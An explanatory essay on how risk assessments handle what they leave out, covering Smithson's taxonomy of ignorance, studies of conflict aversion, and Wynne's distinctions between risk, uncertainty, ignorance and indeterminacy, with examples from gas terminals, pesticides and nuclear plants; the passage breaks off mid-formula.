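# Taxonomies of ignorance and indeterminacy, and how risk assessments can represent unknown unknowns

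## What does a risk assessment leave out, and why did sociologists study it?

A risk assessment is a structured estimate of the harm that an activity, product or technology might cause. Governments and companies commission one before they license a drug, choose a site for a chemical plant or approve a pesticide. The assessor asks what could go wrong, then estimates how likely and how bad each identified hazard would be. A hazard that nobody thought of, or that someone thought of and left out, gets neither estimate, and readers of the finished document cannot easily tell that it is missing.

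Since the 1980s, a small number of sociologists, joined by some philosophers and historians of science, have studied what risk assessments leave out as a subject in its own right. They argue that there are several kinds of not knowing, and that the people who produce knowledge also shape, often without meaning to, what stays unknown. Michael Smithson, of the Australian National University, and Brian Wynne, a British sociologist of science, each drew up one of the two best-known classifications.

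### Probabilities, scenarios and the list behind them

The standard measure of risk multiplies the probability of a harmful event by the size of the harm:

R = P × C

Here P is the probability of the event over some period and C is its consequence, often a number of deaths. When several events could happen, the assessor adds up the products:

R = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

Wynne (1984), in *Risk Assessment of Technological Systems*, sets out this conventional definition and the complaints against it. An activity that kills one person every year and an activity that kills a thousand people once in a thousand years both score one death a year, although most people would regard them as very different. The score also depends on which measure the assessor picks, and this choice can make a plant look much more or less dangerous. Workers may want to know the risk per hour worked, a manager the risk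 per unit of output, and a neighbour the risk per year of living next door.

More basically, the sum depends on a list of n events, which somebody has to write down before multiplying anything.

Leaving out the probabilities does not remove the problem. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde point out in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty* that many economists still insist on this distinction. In this sense, "risk" is a situation rather than a number, one in which people take both the possible outcomes and their probabilities as known. Under uncertainty, they know the main possible outcomes but not the probabilities.

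Planners who distrust probabilities often turn to scenarios. A scenario is a course of events that leads from a starting point to an outcome. For example, a valve sticks, the pressure rises, the operator misreads a gauge, and the tank bursts. Engineers use scenarios too, and draw them as diagrams called event trees and fault trees. An event tree traces a failure forward to its possible consequences, and a fault tree traces a disaster back to its possible causes. Engineers usually estimate a probability for each branch.

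An example adapted from Faulkner and colleagues shows what all these methods have in common. A gambler who has only played European roulette sits down at an American wheel. The European wheel has 37 pockets, numbered 0 to 36. The American wheel has an extra pocket, marked 00, which she has never heard of.

She gives each of her 37 pockets a probability of 1/37. These add up to 1, so she can't tell from the sum that a pocket is missing. She expects to lose an average of about 2.7 per cent of her stake on a single-number bet, which pays 35 to 1, but on the wheel in front of her the average loss is about 5.3 per cent. If she suspected that the wheel was crooked and refused to assign any probabilities, she would still be considering only 37 of the 38 possible outcomes. If she instead wrote scenarios for red, black and zero, none of them would cover a ball in 00. She could add a line for "anything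 else", but she would then need a probability for that line, and she couldn't derive one from what she knows about European roulette.

People who assess real technologies are in her position, but with far longer lists. The Rasmussen study, a large analysis of the safety of American nuclear reactors, sorted the possible radioactive releases into 14 categories to keep the work manageable. Wynne notes that analysts in such an exercise can't be sure they have found every serious release or every route to it. Even after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, people could still dispute whether the study had described that sequence of events.

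His best evidence is Mandl and Lathrop's comparison of fifteen risk analyses written for decisions about where to put liquefied gas terminals in four countries. Some analysts counted ship collisions and others only ruptured storage tanks. One took 15 per cent of a single tank as the largest credible spill, while others assumed at least a whole tank. For Point Conception in California, three reports' estimates of the probability of an accident killing ten or more people differed by a factor of ten thousand. Different models and guesses produced much of this spread, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of leaving hazards off the list. But it does show that all fifteen analyses left out sabotage, an obvious hazard at a gas terminal.

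### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

Any of those analysts could have named sabotage as a gap, which would have made it a known unknown. An unknown unknown is something that an assessor does not know and does not realize is missing. Faulkner and colleagues add that a gap counts as known only if the person is aware of it at the time of the decision. A hazard that the assessor could have recalled, but did not have in mind while drawing up the list, is left out of the assessment just as one she had never heard of would be.

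By these definitions, the roulette player has one unknown inside another. She knows that she does not know where the ball will land, but she does not know that there is a 38th pocket, or that she lacks this knowledge. She can therefore ask the right question without having the true answer among the possibilities she considers. Faulkner and colleagues also describe a gambler who has thought of an outcome and wrongly ruled it out, for instance because 12 has come up three times running and she believes it cannot come up again. That gambler can reconsider the outcomes she ruled out, whereas the first player cannot reconsider 00 because she has never heard of it.

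Smithson (2019), in *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, argues that an assessor cannot list her own unknown unknowns. To say "I don't know that I don't know X", she must already have X in mind, which makes the statement false. Other people can say it about her, and she can say it about her past self. If Smithson is right, a team of assessors cannot find its unknown unknowns just by thinking harder. It needs reviewers who know different things, or it will find out from events. Smithson thinks one variety is easier to address, the "false conviction", in which a person wrongly believes that she knows something. She can check such a belief against several sources, or try to explain it to a novice and notice where she can't.

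The terms "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" became famous in 2002, when Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, used them at a news briefing. Scholars disagree about where they came from. In *Why Science Does Not Know*, a 2021 history of the study of scientific ignorance, Wehling says that the philosopher Ann Kerwin most probably coined "unknown unknowns", as distinct from "known unknowns", in *None Too Solid*, a 1993 essay on medical ignorance. Faulkner and colleagues write that engineers were already familiar with the distinction in the 1950s.

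Printed sources contradict Wehling here. Lighter (2011), in a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list titled *unknown unknowns*, quotes the phrase from a 1969 US Senate hearing on the defence budget, in a passage about how hard it is to estimate production costs. People were already shortening it to "unk-unk" by then. The OSD Historical Office's *Adapting to Flexible Response*, an official history of American weapons buying, describes a 1968 industry study that drew nearly the same distinction. Hudson Drake, a participant from the aerospace company North American Rockwell, separated the technical problems that a contractor foresees and can price from "unanticipated unknowns", whose cost nobody can estimate. On the C-5A transport aircraft, for example, engineers had to develop beryllium brakes after the standard ones proved inadequate.

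The 1950s date is less certain. Faulkner and colleagues take it from a 1992 work by Wideman, and Lighter could not confirm a 1950 example he had come across. We can safely conclude that defence engineers had the phrase by the late 1960s and that Kerwin did not invent it. She set the pair among other forms of not knowing, such as error, taboo, denial and the tacit knowledge that people do not realise they have.

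### Why sociologists took up the subject

The engineers wanted to quantify surprises, while sociologists asked why particular things stay unknown and whether scientists contribute to this. Ludwik Fleck, a Polish bacteriologist, had already argued that they do in his 1935 book *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact*. He argued that training in a "thought style" teaches scientists to see certain things at a glance but makes them lose the ability to see whatever contradicts those things. Hardly anyone took up this part of his work for several decades.

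Sociologists occasionally wrote about ignorance in the meantime. *The role of the category of ignorance in sociological theory* (1962), for example, explored when ignorance might be good for a society. But according to Wehling, most people after the Second World War regarded what science did not yet know as a temporary gap that research would soon fill. Their confidence weakened from the 1960s on, with the disputes over air and water pollution, pesticides and nuclear power. Critics charged that scientists had failed to foresee the damage and, in some cases, to notice it once it had begun, as with the refrigerant gases that were destroying the ozone layer.

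Wynne describes two British disputes that show what interested sociologists in such controversies. In 1977 a public inquiry at Windscale considered a proposed plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. The chairman, the nuclear industry and the government agencies wanted to assess the risks of that one plant. The objectors expected the plant to create momentum for more nuclear development, including fast breeder reactors and a trade in plutonium, and wanted to assess all of it. The chairman dismissed this as emotive. Wynne thinks both sides were reasoning sensibly given their positions. Insiders could leave the later decisions for later because they expected to have a say in them, but outsiders expected to have none and had to object to everything at once. More exact measurements of the plant could not have settled which consequences the inquiry should assess.

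The other dispute concerned the weedkiller 2,4,5-T. In the late 1970s the government's scientific advisory committee on pesticides judged it safe, and rejected as unscientific a large dossier of suspected injuries from the farm workers' union. Under further pressure the committee added that the product was safe if people manufactured, distributed and used it properly. The union's members knew that drums often arrived with the labels defaced or missing, and that a farm worker could seldom refuse to spray when the protective equipment was broken. Wynne concedes that the union's evidence of harm was circumstantial, so the case does not prove that the weedkiller injured people. But the committee had relied on laboratory tests done under controlled conditions, and had left out circumstances that the people doing the spraying could have described.

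Sociologists took a theory for these cases from the "strong programme", a school in the sociology of scientific knowledge that David Bloor made famous in the 1970s. Bloor's symmetry principle requires explaining true and false beliefs by the same types of cause, natural as well as social. A historian who cites rivalry and training to explain why chemists once believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, also has to consider them when she explains why chemists came to believe in oxygen. Opponents of the programme thought that social causes explain only mistakes, and that logic and evidence are enough to explain why scientists believe something true.

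In a 1985 paper, *Toward a Social Theory of Ignorance*, Smithson extended the principle to ignorance. He reasoned that if social influences help determine what people know, they must also affect what people do not know, so "a complete sociology of knowledge requires a sociology of ignorance". He used "ignorance" broadly, for error and every kind of not knowing, while Wynne later used it for only one kind.

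Bloor's principle is about beliefs, and a person who has never heard of a hazard has no belief about it, true or false. Smithson's inference therefore needs the further premise that whatever leads scientists to study one question also leads them to pass over others. This is hard to deny for research money, since a grant spent on one study cannot be spent on another. It is harder to show for a hazard that nobody had conceived of, because nobody ever chose to ignore it. Fleck's account of training may help with such cases, but historians would still have little evidence to work from, because an absence of belief usually leaves none of the papers and arguments that a belief does. *Agnotology* (2014), a *Social Epistemology* paper on ignorance and absence, lists the lack of symmetry in explanation among the field's methodological challenges. Wehling regards Smithson's paper as highly influential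 but also finds little in it about how ignorance comes about.

### What "socially constructed" means here

Smithson and those who followed him say that ignorance is socially constructed. They mean that what people don't know and which gaps they treat as important depend partly on their interests, training, institutions and negotiations with one another. Smithson (1993), in *Ignorance and science*, denies that ignorance is merely "part of the phenomenon" under study.

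Wynne illustrates this with the survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. After 1945 the authorities tried to establish how much radiation survivors had received by asking where they had been at the time. Many apparently said they had been out of town, because exposure had come to carry a strong stigma. When the government later offered survivors free welfare services, many of the same people said they had been in town. This raised the count of exposed people and changed the risk estimates.

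Stigma and welfare policy changed what the authorities knew about how many people were in each city when the bomb fell, but not the number itself. So the claim does not make facts a matter of opinion. It also allows for natural causes of ignorance, since some things are hard to find out whoever is looking. Nor does it imply a cover-up. The survivors were not trying to distort anybody's risk estimates, unlike the tobacco companies that spent decades obscuring the link between smoking and lung cancer.

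### From a paper to a small field

Around the time of Smithson's 1985 paper, two better-known scholars, the sociologist Robert Merton and the philosopher of science Jerome Ravetz, published their own accounts of scientific ignorance. The three had little to do with one another, and the subject remained obscure. Smithson (1989), in *The Social Construction of Ignorance*, complained that mainstream social scientists mostly addressed ignorance only implicitly, in what they wrote about knowledge.

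In 1993, S. Holly Stocking, a media researcher, brought several of these people together at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Smithson, Ravetz and Kerwin all spoke, and Kerwin's essay on medical ignorance appeared with the other papers in a special issue of the journal *Knowledge*. Stocking's *On Drawing Attention to Ignorance* (1998) proposed a "sociology of scientific ignorance" to complement the sociology of scientific knowledge. It cited three projects already under way: her own work with Lisa Holstein on how scientists and journalists make claims about what is not known, research by Wynne and Mike Michael on members of the public who knowingly remain ignorant of science, and Robert Proctor's study of the politics behind the gaps in cancer research.

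Her name for the field did not catch on. Wehling gives two reasons: the sociology of scientific knowledge was losing its leading position by the late 1990s, and philosophers, historians and ethnographers were joining the study of ignorance, so a label with "sociology" in it no longer fitted.

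## What does Smithson's taxonomy of ignorance distinguish?

Smithson's 1989 book, *Ignorance and Uncertainty*, defines ignorance in a broad sense that includes error, and uses a tree to divide it into nine kinds. In a 2026 interview, ANU Reporter's *Rethinking what we think we know about ignorance*, he recalls that for years nobody seemed to read the book. Researchers in biology, environmental science and other fields began to take up his work only in the early 2000s.

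### Ignorant from whose point of view?

Smithson (2022) restates the definition in *Ignorance*: person A is ignorant from person B's viewpoint if A does not agree with, or shows no awareness of, ideas that B "defines as actually or potentially valid". This includes wrong beliefs as well as missing ones. A and B can be the same person, as when someone remembers what she did not know last year. B need not think that A ought to know the ideas in question.

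B does not have to be right, either. In the dispute over the weedkiller 2,4,5-T, the farm workers' union thought that the advisory committee was ignorant of how people really sprayed, while the committee thought that the union did not understand scientific evidence. On Smithson's definition, each can be ignorant from the other's viewpoint. A sociologist can therefore study who calls whom ignorant, and with what effect, without first settling whether the weedkiller injures people. The definition does not help a risk assessor, who does have to settle that question. It would also make her ignorant from the viewpoint of someone who wrongly believes that the weedkiller controls the weather.

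The definition does not separate concealment from not knowing, because B can judge only by what A says and does. Suppose a manufacturer knows that its product causes rashes and keeps quiet. A regulator who has independently found out about the rashes sees no sign that the manufacturer knows about them, so from the regulator's viewpoint the manufacturer is ignorant.

Calling somebody ignorant is also an insult. "When we attribute ignorance, we're being demeaning," Smithson told ANU Reporter, and he complained that there is no neutral vocabulary for unknowns. In *Understanding Uncertainty*, Bammer and Smithson (2008) avoid the insult by using "uncertainty" as their general term, though they concede that "ignorance" would be more accurate. This makes "uncertainty" ambiguous, because it is also the name of one branch of the taxonomy.

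### Being ignorant and ignoring

The main division in the tree comes from two English expressions. A person can be ignorant of something, or she can ignore it. Smithson calls the first "error" and the second "irrelevance", and divides them as follows:

- Error
  - Distortion: confusion, inaccuracy
  - Incompleteness: absence, uncertainty (probability, ambiguity, vagueness)
- Irrelevance: untopicality, taboo, undecidability

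Bammer and Smithson connect the two main branches with two ways of treating a fact that does not fit people's view of the world. People can adjust their view to include the fact, often just by admitting that they don't understand it, or they can declare it irrelevant and carry on as before.

Distortion means holding a wrong belief, through either confusion or inaccuracy. Confusion is mistaking one thing for another, and Smithson gives the example of trying to write on paper with a tablet's stylus. Inaccuracy is having the right thing in mind but misjudging it, such as thinking there is $50 in your wallet when there is $20. Bammer and Smithson report that in intelligence work the two can be so entangled that separating them does not help much.

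Incompleteness means that some of the information is missing. If all of it is missing, as when a visitor has never heard the name of the street she is standing in, Smithson calls this absence. If she has part of it, he calls this uncertainty, which comes in three varieties:

- Probability is not knowing whether something is true or will happen. A juror may think the defendant probably guilty and still not be sure.
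- Ambiguity is having several distinct possibilities. "This food is hot" could mean that it has just left the oven, that it is full of chilli or that somebody stole it.
- Vagueness is having a range on a scale. A friend says that he spent 30 to 40 minutes cooking. Bammer and Smithson also count blurred boundaries here, such as the point at which an object becomes dark.

Smithson's "uncertainty" is therefore wider than Knight's, since it also takes in what Knight called risk.

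The irrelevance branch has three categories. Untopical matters are things people feel no need to know, such as the distance to the sun for most people most of the time. Taboo matters are things people must not know or even ask about, like military secrets or a neighbour's private life. Undecidable matters are things nobody can determine to be true or false. Smithson's example is the liar's paradox ("this sentence is false").

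Smithson does not think that ignoring things is always a fault. In *Four things everyone should know about ignorance*, Smithson (2016) says that privacy, civility and trust all depend on people agreeing not to find certain things out. He also describes specialised knowledge as "coordinated ignorance". For example, a toxicologist on an assessment team does not check the hydrologist's groundwater model, and the team would never finish if she insisted on doing so. In his 2019 essay on unknown unknowns, Smithson adds that anyone who suspended belief about every claim she could not test herself would often be unable to act. Research, adventure and surprise also need unknowns.

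This seems right to me as a description of ordinary life, but sometimes one person benefits from what another doesn't know. For example, a trade secret can protect the manufacturer of a spray while keeping the farm workers who breathe it from knowing what it contains.

### Nine gaps in one assessment

Consider an invented case. A government agency assesses a new weedkiller for wheat fields, and the finished assessment has these gaps:

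| Gap | Place in the tree |
|---|---|
| Local doctors mistook mild poisonings among sprayers for influenza, and the assessors counted them as influenza. | Confusion |
| The assessors took the average dose on a sprayer's skin to be 2 milligrams a day. It is 5. | Inaccuracy |
| There is a 5 per cent chance each year that a storm will wash the product into a stream. Nobody knows which years those will be. | Probability |
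| A survey counts "exposed workers" without explaining whether this means the people who sprayed or everyone on the farm. | Ambiguity |
| The product breaks down in soil in 30 to 90 days. | Vagueness |
| One solvent is a trade secret, and the assessors may not ask what it is. | Taboo |
| The assessors cannot establish whether the extra wheat is worth the loss of some skylarks. | Undecidability |
| Nobody measured how much of the product gets through torn gloves, because the assessors assumed proper use. | Absence and untopicality |
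| One laboratory found tumours in rats, and an equally good laboratory found none. | None |

Some of these classifications are debatable. A philosopher who thinks value judgements can be true or false would say the assessors merely lack the answer about the skylarks, and would classify that row as absence.

The torn gloves belong under two leaves because one gap caused the other. The assessors treated misuse as off the topic, so nobody collected the measurements. A case can therefore fall under more than one of Smithson's leaves, unlike an animal in a zoologist's classification, which belongs to only one species. Recording both leaves is useful because a reader who sees only that data are missing will ask for a laboratory test. If the report also shows that somebody ruled the matter out, the reader can also ask who decided that and why.

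The rat studies are harder to classify. Like the ambiguous survey of "exposed workers", they leave the assessors with two distinct possibilities. But the survey's possibilities come from two readings of a single message, while each laboratory's report is clear. Each laboratory would consider the other to be in error, but the assessors can't adopt either view because they have no reason to believe one laboratory over the other. Smithson later added a category for such cases, "conflictive uncertainty", and considers it his main addition to the tree.

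### When the experts disagree

Smithson based the new category partly on three studies, reported in *Conflict aversion* (1999), of how people react to two equally believable sources. People generally preferred two sources who agreed on an ambiguous message to two who contradicted each other, even when both pairs conveyed the same amount of information. They also found the contradictory sources less credible. Smithson suggests that disagreement may make people suspect the sources are untrustworthy, and that it forces them to disagree with at least one source, whereas people who hear an ambiguous message can agree with both sources and put up with not knowing.

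Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019), in *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, measured the preference in 470 North American adults. Each participant imagined being the head curator of a gallery with room for only one of two collections of 20 artworks. A different pair of experts had checked each collection for forgeries. In one version, the first pair judged that between 8 and 12 of the works were genuine, while in the second pair one expert said 8 and the other said 12. The participants then chose which pair to hire in future.

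Participants chose the unsure pair over the disagreeing pair 65 per cent of the time when they saw a summary, and 57 per cent of the time when they saw a verdict on every artwork. The researchers also offered a third kind of pair, who agreed about every work. When participants saw summaries, they preferred these experts to the unsure ones in 84 per cent of choices and to the disagreeing ones in 82 per cent. The choices were hypothetical.

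Psychologists call both "between 8 and 12" and "either 8 or 12" ambiguous, although in the 1989 tree a range is vague. Smithson (2015), in *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, follows the psychologists' usage and proposes a way to measure ambiguity and conflict separately. Suppose that two judges each give a lowest estimate l and a highest estimate h. Let m₁ and m₂ be the midpoints of their ranges, and m the average of those midpoints. Then one version of his measures is:

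Ambiguity = ½ × [((h₁ − l₁)/2)² + ((h₂ − l₂)/2)²]

Conflict = ½ × [(m₁ − m)² + (m₂ − m)²]

If both art experts say "8 to 12", ambiguity is 4 and conflict is 0. If one says 8 and the other says 12, ambiguity is 0 and conflict is 4. The total is 4 in both cases, so by this measure the participants who avoided the disagreeing pair were not avoiding more uncertainty.

The conflict formula gives zero when two experts' ranges have the same midpoint, even if the ranges differ, as when one expert puts a probability between 0.3 and 0.6 and another puts it between 0.2 and 0.7. Smithson therefore also considers a measure that compares the ends of the ranges, which gives a positive figure here. Smithson's earlier study, *Conflict and ambiguity*, tested five models of such judgements on 395 adults, and no model passed every test.

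In 2015, Smithson still called it "an open question" whether conflict is a separate kind of unknown, and he noted that some mathematicians who work with sets of probabilities don't need the distinction. The art experiment supports only a limited claim, because participants avoided unsure experts and disagreeing experts about equally when they could have experts who agreed. They showed a preference only when they had to choose between the two. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* describes the same pattern with money. People treated conflicting and ambiguous gambles alike when the alternative was a smaller certain sum, but strongly avoided conflict when they compared the two gambles directly.

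Risk assessments are about harm, and the 1999 studies found marked conflict aversion only when the outcome was good. People split almost evenly when it was bad, and even preferred conflict when a bad outcome was very likely. Their judgements of credibility did not change in this way, so an agency that publishes a disagreement between its experts may still lose some of its readers' trust. This gives the agency a reason to print one agreed range instead, but readers of that range could not tell that one of the two laboratories had found no tumours.

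I think the better argument for a separate leaf is practical. The agency needs a more exact measurement to narrow a vague estimate, but to resolve the conflict over the rats, it has to find out what the two laboratories did differently. More exact measurements by each laboratory might only sharpen the disagreement.

### Probability and undecidability

Probability counts as a kind of ignorance because it describes something that is still unknown. An agency may know that a storm will wash weedkiller into the stream in one year out of twenty, which is useful, but it does not know whether this will happen next year. Bammer and Smithson call uncertainty, as the taxonomy defines it, "one of the most manageable kinds of ignorance", and statisticians have spent centuries learning to manage probability, which is one part of it.

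An assessor who reports only probabilities has therefore covered one leaf out of nine. The tree doesn't show how much harm each leaf could involve, so it can't be used to work out what share of the danger she has missed. The storm could matter more than all the other gaps together.

In *Judgment and decision making with unknown states and outcomes*, Smithson (2022) uses "sample space" to mean the whole collection of possible starting points, alternatives and outcomes, which includes the list of outcomes behind a probability. Someone whose list is incomplete has "sample space ignorance". His examples are a zoologist identifying the animals in an unexplored region and a programmer looking for all the bugs in a complex program. Both know they have probably missed something, so the closest category in the taxonomy is absence. The roulette player who has never heard of the 00 pocket also has an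 incomplete list, but she thinks it is complete.

The taxonomy places undecidability under irrelevance, which seems odd. In the 1930s, the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that nobody can prove or disprove from those axioms. Mathematicians took this result seriously, and it looks more like incompleteness that nobody can repair than like irrelevance. Bammer and Smithson describe another sense of undecidability that fits the branch better, because people do set the question of truth aside. A court has to reach a verdict, so it establishes facts for the purposes of the case, in the words of the legal scholar Judith Jones, "with only coincidental regard for objective 'truth'".

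This placement could mislead readers of an assessment. No measurement will establish whether the wheat is worth the skylarks, but this may be the most important question for people who live near the fields. If the agency files it under "irrelevance", they could easily think it does not matter.

### Where does an unnamed unknown go?

The tree has no leaf for meta-ignorance, Smithson's term for being unaware of one's own ignorance. Bammer and Smithson put it in a separate grid, adapted from Kerwin, which combines whether a person knows something with whether they are aware of knowing or not knowing it. The four combinations are known knowns, known unknowns, unknown knowns and unknown unknowns. Unknown knowns are tacit knowledge, such as a jazz musician's practised ability to improvise without thinking about what she knows. Unknown unknowns are meta-ignorance.

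The grid has to be separate because the leaves do not sort ignorance by whether the assessors were aware of it. In the invented assessment, the agency could have reported the chance of a storm, the range for the soil and the secret solvent. It could not have reported that its figure for the skin dose was wrong, because if it had known that the true figure was 5 milligrams, it would have used 5. Nor could it have listed the poisonings that it mistook for influenza. It might have suspected that it had made such errors, but only somebody else could have identified these two. The torn gloves could be a known or an unknown unknown, depending on whether any of the assessors had thought of them.

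The tree can therefore include something that A has not named, as long as B can name it. A hazard that nobody has thought of is harder to place, because then there is no B. Bammer and Smithson answer that people recognise meta-ignorance, their own or their society's, only in hindsight. They give the example of HIV, before which many people believed that communicable diseases were under control and did not realise that they did not know how badly a new virus could strain human capacity to cope.

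Their other example fits this answer less well. Bammer and Smithson recall in the introduction to *Uncertainty and Risk*, the 2008 volume from which they adapted the digest, that until fairly recently people widely believed that all drug users came from dysfunctional homes. Then ordinary parents found the courage to speak out. These parents had known better all along, so by Smithson's definition the experts were already ignorant from the parents' viewpoint. The experts needed hindsight only because they had not asked. With HIV, there was nobody to ask about the virus before it appeared. Some questions cannot arise until somebody has made an earlier discovery. As Bammer and Smithson point out, people can find out whether they know how to treat a disease only once they have discovered it.

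One could add a tenth leaf for "things that nobody has thought of". A reader suggested something similar in the comments on Smithson's 2019 essay, arguing that it is meaningful and true to say that A does not know the things A has yet to identify. Her example was a company executive who reads a report on a reorganisation and doesn't notice that it leaves out the effects on executives. Smithson repeated the essay's point that the executive could not name this omission while unaware of it.

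His reply is correct about any particular omission, but it does not refute the reader's general statement. Someone can say "there are hazards I have not thought of" without contradicting herself, just as she can say that some of her beliefs are probably false without knowing which. A tenth leaf would therefore make sense, but no assessor could write anything specific on it. The agency could print the same sentence in every assessment, whether the weedkiller was harmless or had a serious hazard that nobody had found.

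## How does Wynne separate uncertainty, ignorance and indeterminacy?

Smithson's tree classifies what a person has wrong or is missing. Wynne (1992), in *Uncertainty and environmental learning*, classified what regulators do not know when they make decisions about environmental damage, sorting it into risk, uncertainty, ignorance and indeterminacy. According to the overview *Post-Normal Science*, he started from the goal of preventing damage. Preventing damage, rather than documenting it afterwards, means acting on partial knowledge of events that have not happened yet.

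### The four terms

Suppose a town wants to run its buses on hydrogen. Its engineers have records of thousands of identical valves, so they know how often one leaks and what such a leak does. Wynne, like Knight, calls this a risk. The engineers also know that leaked hydrogen could collect under the workshop roof and explode. This is an uncertainty, because few towns have run such workshops and nobody can say how often it would happen.

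Wynne uses "ignorance" to mean unknown unknowns, so examples can be recognised only in hindsight. In his conference slides, *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle*, Wynne (2019) gives the example of CFCs, a group of refrigerant gases. Assessors approved them in the 1960s without knowing that they would drift up to the stratosphere, or how they would react there. More careful answers to the assessors' questions would not have helped, because none of the questions was about the stratosphere. People in this position, he writes, "don't even know the correct questions to ask". His concept of ignorance is close to Smithson's meta-ignorance, although he usually applies it to a whole scientific community rather than one person.

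Indeterminacy covers two problems. One is that a causal chain can be open because what happens next depends on what people do. The valve records come from depots where trained staff inspected every valve monthly. Whether this town's staff will still do so in fifteen years depends on budgets, managers and habits that do not exist yet, so the engineers cannot look up the answer.

Wynne (2005), in *Some Preliminary Issues for Thinking About Risk and Hydrogen*, makes this argument about nuclear power stations. Assessors take component failure rates from existing plants, so they assume that people will manufacture, maintain and inspect the components of future plants at least as well. He accepts that this assumption may have been right most of the time, but thinks assessors should ask whether it holds in each case instead of treating reliability as a property of the metal.

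The other problem is that people forget the conditions under which a finding holds. Wynne calls such a finding conditional knowledge, which has the form "if C, then F", where C is the setting of the study and F is the result. The valve records support the statement "if somebody inspects the valves monthly, 1 per cent of them leak each year". A consultant copies "1 per cent" into a table, an official copies it into a licence, and by then nobody remembers that the figure depends on monthly inspections.

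The two problems often occur together. During the BSE ("mad cow disease") epidemic, British regulations required slaughterhouses to remove infectious nervous tissue from cattle and keep it out of human food. According to Wynne, the government's experts assumed that slaughterhouses always did this, and nobody tested this assumption for more than five years. The chain was open because it depended on the daily work of slaughterhouse staff, and the experts had forgotten that their conclusions depended on it too.

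Ignorance and indeterminacy are still worth separating because they call for different remedies. An assessor can recover a forgotten condition by going back to the original study and comparing its setting with her own. When a causal chain is open, however, more reading can't settle whether the condition will hold. Somebody has to keep it true, for example by paying for inspections, or plan for its failure.

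By 2019 Wynne had added a fifth term, ambiguity, for disagreement about what an issue means to people and whether it is only about risk. He also credited Andy Stirling, another science policy researcher, with improving the scheme.

### Why the terms do not form a scale

In the 2019 slides, Wynne calls risk, uncertainty, ignorance and indeterminacy "incommensurate" dimensions. He rejects the idea that they lie on a line from risk, where people know most, to ignorance or indeterminacy, and that research moves a problem along this line until it becomes an ordinary risk. He complains that institutions usually reduce all the dimensions to risk. When officials do admit to scientific uncertainty, he says, they take it to mean that more research of the same sort will soon give them control.

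His reason is that indeterminacy can lie beneath a finding that looks certain. Imagine that the valve records cover 10,000 valves for a year and that 100 of them leaked. The estimated rate is 1 per cent, and the standard error, a measure of how far chance might have shifted the estimate, is:

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points

With a million valves, the standard error would fall to 0.01 percentage points. But all the valves had monthly inspections, so the extra data would not help estimate the leak rate for uninspected valves, which could be 2 per cent or 40. The engineers have estimated P(leak | inspection), but the town may need P(leak | no inspection).

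Precision can limit a finding's scope, meaning the range of circumstances it covers. Wynne argues that risk assessors wrongly prioritize precision over scope. A laboratory gets an exact result by holding everything else fixed, but a depot or a farm might not meet those conditions.

He accepts that there can be more or less of a given kind of unknown. According to the same slides, nobody can measure ignorance precisely, but there is probably more of it when companies hurry to sell products based on immature science. But he denies that ignorance can be converted into an equivalent amount of uncertainty, as pence can be converted into pounds.

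In 1992 Wynne criticised Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz for treating the unknown as a scale from small to large. Their scheme sorts problems by two quantities, "systems uncertainties" and "decision stakes". When both are low, ordinary applied science is enough. At medium levels, the problem calls for the judgement of a professional consultant, such as a surgeon or an engineer. If either is high, their *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (1993) recommends "post-normal science", in which everyone with a stake in the issue helps to check the quality of the scientific advice. Funtowicz describes this as a complement to the other two methods, not a replacement.

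Wynne's criticism is partly unfair to this version of the scheme. Funtowicz and Ravetz use it to choose a method for a problem, which does not require them to claim that ignorance is merely a large uncertainty. But somebody has to judge how large the uncertainties are before choosing the method. A person who has forgotten a condition will think they are small and leave the problem to the usual specialists.

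### Where does a gas terminal end?

Wynne developed part of this view before he had the four terms. In his 1984 paper on risk assessment, he distinguished two types of uncertainty. One lies within the system being studied, such as a badly known failure rate. The other arises because analysts define the system itself differently, often without noticing. Open causal chains help to explain why. An analyst cannot put an open chain into a calculation, so she has to close it with an assumption, and her colleague may close it somewhere else. Wynne also used "indeterminate" in the 1984 paper for some of the factors within the system, so the word had a narrower meaning then than in 1992.

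His main technical example is Mandl and Lathrop's comparison of the fifteen gas terminal analyses. Some analysts treated the ships as part of the terminal and counted collisions between them, while others set the terminal's boundary at the shore and counted only ruptured tanks. The analysts also used different models of how escaping gas spreads and catches fire. Some assumed that only blast would kill people, and others assumed that heat would. Three of the four terminals were for liquefied natural gas and the other was for liquefied petroleum gas, which is easier to store, but Wynne reports that the analysts' choices affected the results more than this physical difference did.

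Across the four sites, the estimated risk of an accident killing ten or more people varied by a factor of a hundred million. Some of that could reflect real differences between the sites. The three reports on Point Conception are a fairer comparison because they cover the same site. Their estimates of the risk of such an accident differed by a factor of ten thousand, but their estimates of the risk to the population as a whole differed by only about a factor of ten.

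This gap between ten and ten thousand can arise when one analyst expects frequent small spills and rules out large ones, while another expects rare large ones. Their averages can be similar, but the first analyst will find almost no chance of ten deaths in one accident. Readers of a single report would not have learned about the disagreement. Two of the reports gave different probabilities for the same event, and neither mentioned the other's estimate. Five of the fifteen reports did not discuss uncertainty.

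Wynne concludes that the disagreement is an unstated conflict over what the technology is, which the analysts might reduce by negotiating but not by observing more exactly. He is right about the ships, since no experiment can establish whether a ship approaching the terminal counts as part of it. But his claim is wrong, or at least too strong, about the gas clouds, because engineers could release some gas and watch how it spreads. The terminals are therefore a mixed case that also involves a good deal of simple lack of knowledge. Wynne himself presents them as the narrow end of a range, where the differences between analysts are detailed and technical.

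A formula that he takes from an analyst named Cox isolates the choice of system better. It gives the number of workers who die for each unit of a product, such as a year's supply of electricity:

R = Σ aⱼ Qⱼ Lⱼ rⱼ, summed over every stage j in the set J

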